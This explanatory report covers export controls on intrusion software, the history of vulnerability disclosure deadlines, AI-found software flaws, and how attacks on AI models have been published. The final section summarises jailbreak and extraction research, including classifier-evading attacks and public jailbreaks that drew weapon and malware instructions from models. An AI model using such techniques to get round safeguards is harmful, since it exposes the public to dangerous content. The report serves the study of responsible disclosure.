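Even if the Commerce Department had written a milder rule, the United States would still have been bound by the wording it had accepted in 2013. After criticism from a House committee, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised in March 2016 that the government would try to remove the controls on intrusion software altogether, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The attempt failed that December because any change needed the consent of every member.

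This time the American delegation had brought security specialists. One was Katie Moussouris, who had set up programmes for reporting flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she described working with another outside expert, Iain Mulholland, to explain to negotiators how people report flaws and respond to attacks. (She cited this experience in 2026 when she opposed the export order on Claude Fable 5, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.)

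In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", to narrow the control on tools by emphasising "command and control" of intrusion software, and to exclude products that only deliver basic updates.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. The researcher in Chicago could now send the explanation to Norway. But the exemption does not cover sharing know-how with researchers who have no role in the repair. It would have let Willcox explain his exploits to Microsoft, but not ask experts elsewhere for advice on improving them.

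### The American rule of 2021

In October 2021 the Commerce Department published a new rule that put the amended control into American law. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), a standing permission to export to most countries without applying for a licence.

ACE depends mainly on who receives an item and what they will do with it. It excludes all exports to embargoed countries and most exports to government agencies in countries that the United States regards as a security concern, such as China. Among private recipients in many of those countries, it covers banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, as well as anyone fixing a flaw or responding to an attack. Exporters cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that someone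 will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission.

| What someone sends abroad | Draft of 2015, never in force | Rule in force since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Published exploits and explanations | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished exploit, to the company that can fix the flaw | No licence, according to the bureau | No licence |
| An unpublished explanation of how to build it, to the same company | Probably a licence | No licence |
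| The same explanation, to a fellow researcher | Licence, except for Canada | No licence for most countries |
| A tool for controlling infected phones, to a government agency in China | Licence | Licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that a researcher can privately send an exploit and an explanation to a foreign company without an export license if the aim is to fix the flaw. The bureau also dropped its demand for source code.

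The new rule still leaves some awkward cases. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a Chinese government agency's systems can explain it without a licence, but needs one to send a tool that delivers the exploit, even for a repair. But the Bureau of Industry and Security received only twelve comments on the rule, according to *Information Security Controls* (2022), its notice delaying the rule's start. This suggests the changes had met most of the objections of 2015.

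### The case for controlling spyware

The control was meant to address a serious problem, the sale of spyware to repressive governments. In July 2015, leaked files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, listed customers in countries including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. Lawsuits against companies that supplied such governments had produced unclear results. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, written with EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other groups, Anderson (2015) argued that a narrow export control could help. The most sophisticated products came from member countries. They were expensive, their makers sold them mainly to governments, and customers depended on the makers for continued support, so officials had a fairly small trade to watch. Officials would also know about the sales they approved.

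Anderson and the groups conceded that export controls were "not a panacea", since companies elsewhere could still sell spyware. They wanted to keep the control but restore the mass-market exemption and limit the restriction on know-how to government customers or to military and police purposes.

There is little evidence that the control reduced spyware sales. Britain was already controlling Gamma's exports before the 2013 agreement, according to an Access Now report. Many surveillance tools also needed licences because they contained encryption, so a refused sale was not necessarily due to the new control. The Hacking Team files prove that a company in a member country had sold to repressive governments, but a customer list does not show how many sales came after the control took effect. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits, announced in November 2014 that it was moving to Singapore,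 which is not a member. If the control prompted the move, it shows that sellers took the rules seriously but could escape them by relocating.

### Defining the technique or the buyer

The drafters described how spyware works, but ordinary software works the same way. Bratus and colleagues cited Detours, a Microsoft library that changes how other programs run so that engineers can monitor or repair them. BlackICE, an early Windows firewall, installed itself by a similar method. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that the members had foreseen part of this problem and exempted several kinds of product, including debuggers and software that prevents copying, but no short list could cover every legitimate use of such a basic technique.

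Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that sends data off a device without the informed permission of its user or owner. Spyware has to do this to be useful, while an exploit that only demonstrates a flaw does not. Their definition would have spared most researchers, but it would not distinguish a police force with a warrant from a secret police force hunting dissidents, since both take data without permission. An official would have to know who is buying the software and how they intend to use it to tell the two apart.

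Rules based on the buyer are harder to apply than rules based on a technical definition. An engineer can check a program against a definition, but a customer can lie about its plans or pass the program on. Still, a technical definition alone could never have been enough for intrusion software, because a researcher and a spy may use the same exploit.

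## How software security settled on disclosure deadlines

Researchers and software makers took about 25 years to settle, largely among themselves, on coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline, most often 90 days. They had done so by the time the Wassenaar members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" from export licences in 2017. AI systems now find flaws so quickly that Anthropic, for one, is cutting the deadline to 30 or 45 days.

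### CERT and the mailing lists

In November 1988, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators had no agreed place to exchange warnings, so within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a software flaw could report it to CERT/CC, which passed the report to the software's maker, or vendor, and generally published an advisory only once a fix existed.

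Under this system, a vendor faced no penalty for doing nothing. Some flaws remained unfixed for months or years, and the people running the affected machines didn't know about them. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in detail, often with working exploits. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that intruders already traded such information, so secrecy mainly kept it from administrators. They also expected public embarrassment to make vendors fix flaws they had ignored when reported privately.

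Vendors thought the lists were helping criminals. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Scott Culp of the company's security response centre called publishing exploits "information anarchy" and complained that researchers had given the worms' creators a blueprint. Microsoft had already released fixes for the flaws those worms used, but many customers had not installed them. Culp's complaint was therefore strongest against publishing exploits soon after a fix, and applied less to cases where the vendor never produced one.

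The first written policies tried to accommodate both researchers and vendors. In 2000 a researcher using the name Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to reply to a report. If the vendor stayed silent, the researcher could publish, but a vendor that kept in touch could have longer. That October CERT/CC stopped waiting indefinitely for vendors and announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, with or without a fix. This deadline, unlike RFPolicy's, did not depend on how the vendor behaved.

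In 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed an internet standard under which vendors would reply to a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft after the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, decided it was the wrong body to regulate researchers' conduct. No other body had the authority to impose a common deadline, so each researcher who found a flaw set their own. Some vendors had their lawyers respond to reports.

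### Project Zero's 90 days

In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products. It gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Because Google paid the researchers, they did not need a vendor's reward money or goodwill, and could publish when a vendor missed the deadline.

In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft accused Google of playing "gotcha" in a way that hurt customers. Refusing the two-day extension had no obvious benefit for users, and within weeks Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix nearly ready. Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline, which other researchers also adopted, including some who attack AI models.

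### A report from day 0 to publication

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a Windows flaw that the team reported to Microsoft on July 17, 2025, with a deadline of October 15. Microsoft received a detailed technical description and notice of the deadline on the day of the report.

That summer, Project Zero also began announcing that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) explains that each announcement names the vendor, the product and the two dates, but does not describe the flaw. Customers can therefore see how long Microsoft, for example, has known about a flaw in Windows, without attackers learning much about it.

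According to the policy wording that Google Project Zero (2019) sends to vendors, the team publishes the details 30 days after a fix becomes available to users, so that they have time to install it. If Microsoft had released a fix on September 9, the team would have published the details on October 9. A fix on October 14, just inside the deadline, would have delayed publication until November 13. Without a fix or a grace period, the team would have published on October 15.

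The disclosure deadline still applies if the vendor doesn't reply. The finder can ask CERT/CC or another national coordinator to locate the right person at the vendor and press for an answer.

Disclosure deadlines are shorter when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps their victims from defending themselves. Google adopted a seven-day limit for such cases in 2013, and Anthropic's policy has the same limit. A vendor often cannot repair the flaw properly in a week, but it can warn users or tell them which feature to switch off.

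Disclosure is hardest to schedule when a flaw affects several vendors. A chipmaker may fix its driver on time and send the update to phone makers, who then take months to pass it on. Willis (2025), announcing Project Zero's new notices, wrote that users are safe only when they have installed the update on their own devices. The finder has to tell every affected company and get them to agree on one date, and each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. In 2017 researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors. The companies agreed to stay silent until January 9, 2018, more than seven months after the first reports. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux's public source code and began working out the reason, so the companies went public on January 3.

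### Evidence on patching and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known study of whether publication speeds up repairs. It combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. A respected intermediary therefore seems to help too, although CERT/CC may simply have taken on the more important reports.

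These flaws were not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the same group's figures for 2001 to 2003 without adjusting for other differences. In that plot, vendors did not fix public flaws faster, contrary to what most people would expect. One possible reason is that finders report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first. The estimated effect of public disclosure on how fast vendors fix flaws therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates severity from publicity.

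The study also measured actual publication, while a modern deadline works mainly through the threat of it. Project Zero's record is more direct evidence about deadlines. When the team started, a patch could take six months, according to SoftwareReviews' *Project Zero Extends Its Vulnerability Disclosure Agreement to 90 Days*, but vendors came to fix 97.7% of the bugs it reported within the deadline. Google's later figures show that the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. There is no comparison group, and vendors probably give a report from Google more attention than one from a student. Still, vendors almost always met a deadline that several of them had called unreasonable.

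*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, measured the harm done by publishing flaws before they are fixed. It used alerts from intrusion detection systems to compare attacks on flaws that finders had published at once with attacks on flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. After immediate disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. The difference was larger when many flaws came out together, perhaps because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy. If that explanation is right, immediate disclosure has become more dangerous in 2026, because defenders are now busy all the time.

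Neither group compared a 90-day deadline with a 30-day one. Their results support giving vendors a deadline and some time in private before it, but don't show how long that period should be.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The right length depends partly on how likely rediscovery is, and two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. The underlying flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a typical year, and fewer than 1% within 90 days.

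In *Taking Stock: Estimating Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that a second person reported the same flaw within a year in 15% to 20% of cases. For Android, the rate was about 20% within 90 days.

The samples explain much of the gap. Ablon and Bogart could see only rediscoveries that became public, so they missed any that spies or criminals kept secret. Their exploits also came from specialists who may have picked flaws that others would struggle to find. Herr and his colleagues studied products in which many people look for flaws to earn rewards, and counted people who reported what they found. A vendor with a popular product should probably plan on the higher figure. Both figures predate AI systems that can search code by themselves.

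### China's reporting rule

Most governments left these deadlines to researchers and vendors, but China made its own rules, which took effect on September 1, 2021. A vendor must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, usually well before a fix exists. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix unless the vendor and the ministry agree. They also may not release tools made for exploiting the flaw or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

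Officials could use the reports to warn operators of power stations and hospitals. But the ministry shares its database with other agencies, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how reports could pass from it to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft has suggested the rule may help explain why Chinese state hackers have been using more flaws that were previously unknown. Outsiders cannot check how many of those flaws came from the reports.

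The ministry also expected to hear early about flaws in foreign software. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Unlike Western deadlines, the Chinese rule does not limit how long a vendor can keep a flaw from the public, and it gives the state the information while the flaw is most dangerous.

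### The flood of AI reports

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The research group Epoch AI counted newly published flaws of high or critical severity from 21 major organisations. The count reached around 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the announcement. Better models may not explain all of the increase, because more people were also looking for flaws. The count also leaves out unpublished flaws.

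Later that April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked a mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find them just as easily. In a follow-up in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects had so many private reports that they were accidentally breaking their own embargoes, and that working in public from the start would let more volunteers help.

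Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it matters how someone found the flaw. A small model on a desktop computer can find some flaws, while finding others cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Dahlman also expected AI to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, and thought that dropping the embargo would just interrupt maintainers more often. In the end, Stanley kept embargoes but advised colleagues to use them only when necessary. Dahlman's distinction seems logically right to me, but a finder rarely knows whether a cheap model will be able to find the same flaw a month later.

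### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give vendors much less time before it discloses flaws in their software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes, which apply to flaws the company reports from January 1, 2027.

| | Reports made before 2027 | Reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
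| High- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |
| No reply: Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Full technical details, once a patch is available | After 45 days | After 30 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons. AI can now help write fixes, so repairs can take less time than they used to. And a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another, so it may not stay secret for 90 days. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate, so it is hard to judge why the limit should be 30 days rather than 60.

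The first reason is weaker than the second. Besides writing a patch, maintainers have to confirm the report, check that the patch breaks nothing else and get it to users. Anthropic promises to include guidance with each report, and a patch where possible. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports, and it offers some maintainers free scanning and free use of Claude. Vendors can negotiate a longer period if they supply critical infrastructure or if their software needs a change to a shared technical standard.

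Anthropic has not always kept to its existing deadline. Some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. The extension is probably kind to them, but it makes the new deadlines less credible.

Handling vulnerability reports is a burden on the volunteers and contractors who do it for PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. A member of the team reads every report and tries to reproduce it before deciding anything (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers that they decide the timeline. That is true of releasing a fix, but a finder with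 a 30-day deadline decides when the public hears about the flaw.

### The PHP embargo

In 2024 a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a memory problem that might let an outsider take over a web server. Nobody could show a working attack, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that the work stalled repeatedly for months because the security team made decisions by consensus and had too few people.

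On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz sent further attack routes on August 24. The foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent, but Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI sponsored. The two same-day reports are therefore good evidence that similar models find similar flaws, but weaker evidence of how soon an unconnected party would have found this one.

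The fix then needed a long private rollout. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the PHP project publishes source code, and most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian, Red Hat and Docker. The distributors had to prepare their own versions, and Cloudflare and similar companies wrote filters to block attacks on sites that had not updated. Nearly 100 vendors were working towards the same date, October 22.

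The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, but details leaked in the last days before the patch. On October 20 someone posted the two flaws' catalogue numbers on Hacker News, a discussion site, and said that both allowed an attacker to take over a server. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that European and British security agencies then told organisations to prepare for emergency updates. Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. The company deleted it, but copies circulated and helped others build attacks, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP team brought the patch forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21.

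Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, published repaired copies of PHP at 07:41 that morning instead of waiting. Anyone could compare them with the old version to work out what had changed, while most other users still had no update.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), he said that other security companies had confirmed attacks and that Chainguard itself had found the flaw in one night with an AI model and a basic prompt. But one of the original researchers had told the company that day that something was coming in PHP. Knowing which program to search makes a flaw much easier to find, so the episode mainly shows how little an insider has to reveal to put a secret at risk.

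Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that nobody had confirmed a working attack, only people probing servers and trying to exploit them. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if attackers were exploiting the flaws, so both sides accepted the exception. They disagreed about whether failed attempts counted and whether one participant could decide for the rest. Adermann has the better case on the second point, because if any of 100 vendors can end an embargo based on its own reading of the evidence, the most nervous vendor sets the date for everybody.

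Lorenc's worry had some basis, though. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, which was also before the leak on Hacker News. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attempts began shortly after the patches came out.

The embargo failed at the end, but it had already given distributors and Cloudflare weeks to prepare. Under Anthropic's new 30-day limit, the deadline would have been September 10, almost six weeks before the fix was ready, though Anthropic might have granted an extension. Even the extra time did not produce a complete repair. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had to patch seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete fix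 in October.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others, such as distributors and hosting companies, get early notice so that they can prepare.
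3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included the White House and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers make the final decision about who learns of a flaw before it is made public. They are supposed to consider how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each recipient gets only the details its job requires. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, if attackers exploit it, if a public patch reveals it or if the repair stalls.

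Under this plan, governments learn about a flaw before the public does, as they do in China, but they learn about it from the people fixing it, and there is no legal duty to report it within two days. An intelligence agency that learned about the flaw early could still be tempted to use it, so how much the plan differs from China's system depends partly on how much detail officials receive and how soon the patch follows.

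Early notice also has commercial value. In July 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in the website-building software WordPress less than two days after the patch. The security company Searchlight Cyber, which had found the flaw, advertised that its customers had known about it more than two days before the public advisory. OpenAI's criteria would favour a hosting company that protects millions of sites over a customer who had simply paid to hear first.

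The plan does not set the length of the embargo. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long it should be, how to balance wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and what to do about old software that no longer gets updates. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. A longer embargo would only have postponed the danger for the owners of those systems. OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to repair systems that they are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to.

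## How attacks on AI models have been published since 2023

Some researchers who attack AI models have adopted the 90-day deadline from software security, most consistently for attacks that extract training data or parameters. No such custom exists for jailbreaks. One team may warn the developers and then publish its code, another may never release the working details, and a hacker may post screenshots on X within hours of a model's launch.

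### The transferable attack of 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described a program that writes text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Text written to defeat small open-weight models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

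Before publishing in July 2023, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, though it did not say how much notice it gave them. It then released its code but left the full prompts and the most detailed harmful answers out of the paper. Leaving out the prompts gave little protection, since the code could produce new ones. The team expected the examples in the paper to stop working, but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

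This was an early case, when chatbots could do much less harm than they can now and relied mainly on refusal training. The team was sceptical of filters because attackers had beaten every comparable detector in image recognition. Developers added classifier filters anyway, and these were much harder to get past.

### Two extraction attacks and 90 days' notice

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple instruction could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. One answer contained a real email address and phone number.

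A member of the research team noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly on July 11, 2023, but the team did not realise that it was revealing training data until July 31. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published it 90 days later, on November 28, with the working instruction included. In a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they warned that blocking this instruction would not stop the model from memorising its training data, so other instructions might still extract it.

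ChatGPT refused the instruction used in the Google researchers' attack when journalists tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But a test described in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* suggests that the fix did not fully cover the same model on Microsoft's Azure service. Dropbox engineers then found a variant that still extracted training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the company's *Bye Bye Bye*. Dropbox reported it in January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw and made further fixes. Dropbox had already seen ChatGPT misbehave in a similar way, but the Google researchers' paper probably gave it a reason to check whether the flaw exposed training data.

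In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of the parameters of two older OpenAI models for under $20. According to their blog post of the same name (2024), they notified services in December 2023, including every one they knew to be vulnerable and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They published in March 2024, after Google and OpenAI had changed their services to make the attack more expensive, though not impossible.

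OpenAI had given permission for the tests. The team deleted the data it extracted and, at OpenAI's request, withheld the size of GPT-3.5, but published the sizes of older models that OpenAI had retired. Withholding the number protected a trade secret and probably did little for public safety, but it hardly hindered other researchers, who could still study the method.

Other people came across both flaws before publication. By early August 2023 several had noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour, without realising that the text it produced came from its training data. Another team independently found the parameter attack around the same time as Carlini and colleagues. Two cases are too few to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, but a much longer embargo would have risked someone else publishing first.

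### The UK AI Security Institute withholds its code

By 2025 few people could beat the classifiers on the strongest commercial models. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking an early version of its classifiers, participants spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) then reported an automated attack that defeated the classifiers used to block dangerous biology questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

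The team told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing the paper in February 2026. Both companies reproduced the attack and were still working on defences when the paper came out. The paper explains the main idea but omits the code, the attack text and several technical details. To check whether these omissions made the attack harder to copy, the team watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild it from the public paper, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. This was a sensible test, though a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer than the test lasted.

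The team gave three reasons for publishing. No single patch could fix the weakness, capable attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already, and defenders needed to know to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request separately. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, many of which set off alarms. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary user would probably have lost access. Companies could therefore act on the paper immediately, while attackers still had a lot of work to do.

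CNAS argues that jailbreaks became easier to find starting with this attack, and cites the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that took the institute six hours that April. But the institute had all the details it had withheld from everyone else, so its later success is weak evidence that publishing the paper helped other attackers.

### Pliny the Liberator's same-day posts

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models and described them as resistant to jailbreaks. Within hours Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who later posted the Fable 5 screenshots, announced on X that the models had fallen. The post showed them giving instructions for making a nerve agent, methamphetamine and malware. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, notes that Pliny went public instead of reporting privately to OpenAI, which was running a $500,000 contest to find new risks in the models.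 By then Pliny had jailbroken nearly every major OpenAI release for about a year and a half, usually within hours or days. The hacker also keeps a public collection of jailbreak prompts, which more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred. (Pliny doesn't publish everything, and withheld a method in July 2026.)

A private report would have achieved less for this model than for one on OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI could not change copies that people had already downloaded. Same-day posts are more dangerous for hosted models, because the developer could have blocked the prompt after a private report, before anyone else saw it.

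| Case | Who heard first, and how long before | State of the fix at publication | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic; length of notice not stated | Printed examples likely to stop working; weakness still there | Method and code | Full prompts, detailed harmful answers |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI; 90 days | Original instruction blocked in ChatGPT; a variant still worked | Method, working instruction, samples of the data | Most of the extracted text |
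| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | All services known to be vulnerable; about 90 days | Attack more expensive | Method, sizes of retired models | Size of GPT-3.5 |
| Pliny, 2025 | No private report to OpenAI | None | Screenshots of harmful answers | Not stated |
| Davies and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI; at least six weeks | Companies still working on defences | Main idea and results | Code, attack text, some technical details |

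### What academic papers disclose

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published from 2019 to 2024. None clearly stated that the researchers had told a model's maker before publishing, and about half did not discuss ethics at all. Many of the papers described attacks on old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so a warning would often have been pointless. Some researchers may have warned the maker without mentioning it. But even the papers on newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, did not say whether the researchers had warned the company before publishing.

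Researchers differ on whether to release code. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers they examined. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that half released code or prompts and half withheld them. Of the papers that released material, 41% included some countermeasure or advice for defenders, compared with 26% of those that withheld it. Withholding material may make a paper less useful to attackers, but it does not by itself help defenders.

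Recent papers explain more fully how they decided what to publish, but their decisions still differ. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds the prompts that worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but offers them to other researchers on request. *REPRO* (2026) includes source code and starting prompts but not the full set of attacks the code produced, although readers can run the code to produce their own. Both teams published without first notifying the companies, arguing that the techniques were already known. That argument has some merit, but a company may know about a technique without knowing that it works on its latest model.

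Other researchers follow a process closer to the one used for disclosing software flaws. *PrompTrend* (2025) describes reporting critical findings to companies within 48 hours and waiting 90 days before publishing. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) has two sets of materials, one for the public and one with full transcripts for reviewers and affected companies. The researchers can supply a digital fingerprint of the restricted set so an auditor can confirm that all recipients got the same data.

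Companies do not always answer reports of attacks. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reported a privacy attack on hosted models to 28 providers, starting in June 2025. By publication in November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences, but other providers had declined to act or never replied. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported its findings to Anthropic's user-safety email address in April 2026 and again in May. Emails also went to individual safety researchers at addresses listed on Anthropic's papers, and one researcher answered. OpenAI's support staff replied with thanks and passed the report on.

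Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a worse experience with xAI. In October 2025, two months after the company had fixed the Whisper Leak flaw, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak with partly redacted evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Perhaps the report of the privacy flaw reached a security team that knew how to handle it, while nobody was responsible for handling the jailbreak.

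### MLCommons writes down a rule

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has a detailed written policy on what to release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems against known jailbreak techniques. It reports an overall grade for each system, the scoring rules and the measured error rates of its automated judges. It gives results for each type of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all eight systems. It withholds the prompts, templates, code and exact list of attacks, which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine under controlled conditions.

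The team could not take back a published result, so it judged each release by the worst harm that could realistically follow. It considered how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or physical materials. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more specific than an average across systems. It had planned to be similarly cautious about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts said results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The team now expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

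The secrecy is also meant to stop developers from training their models on the test prompts, which could help the models pass without making them any safer in general. The techniques came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so withholding them probably does more to protect the test than to keep jailbreaks from attackers. But the secrecy also means that most outsiders have to trust the results. Maple and colleagues describe only one review of the attack code, by a member organisation, so MLCommons has yet to show that independent researchers can get the access they need.

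### The case for open release

Some of the best arguments for publishing working methods come from researchers who warned companies first. Zou and colleagues wrote that "we believe it is important to disclose this research in full", arguing that their attack was simple, that similar techniques had already appeared in print, and that any dedicated team could have discovered it. If so, withholding the attack would mainly have kept it from people who weren't looking for it. Carlini and colleagues likewise wrote of their own attack that "this vulnerability exists whether or not we report on it."

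Secrecy also misleads people who rely on the safeguards. Around 100 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2023, and apparently none had noticed how readily it could reveal training data. Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn developers against using such models for sensitive data without extreme precautions, and a private report to OpenAI could not have done that. Lent and colleagues say software security specialists largely rejected secrecy as a defence because it is hard to maintain and "creates a false sense of security".

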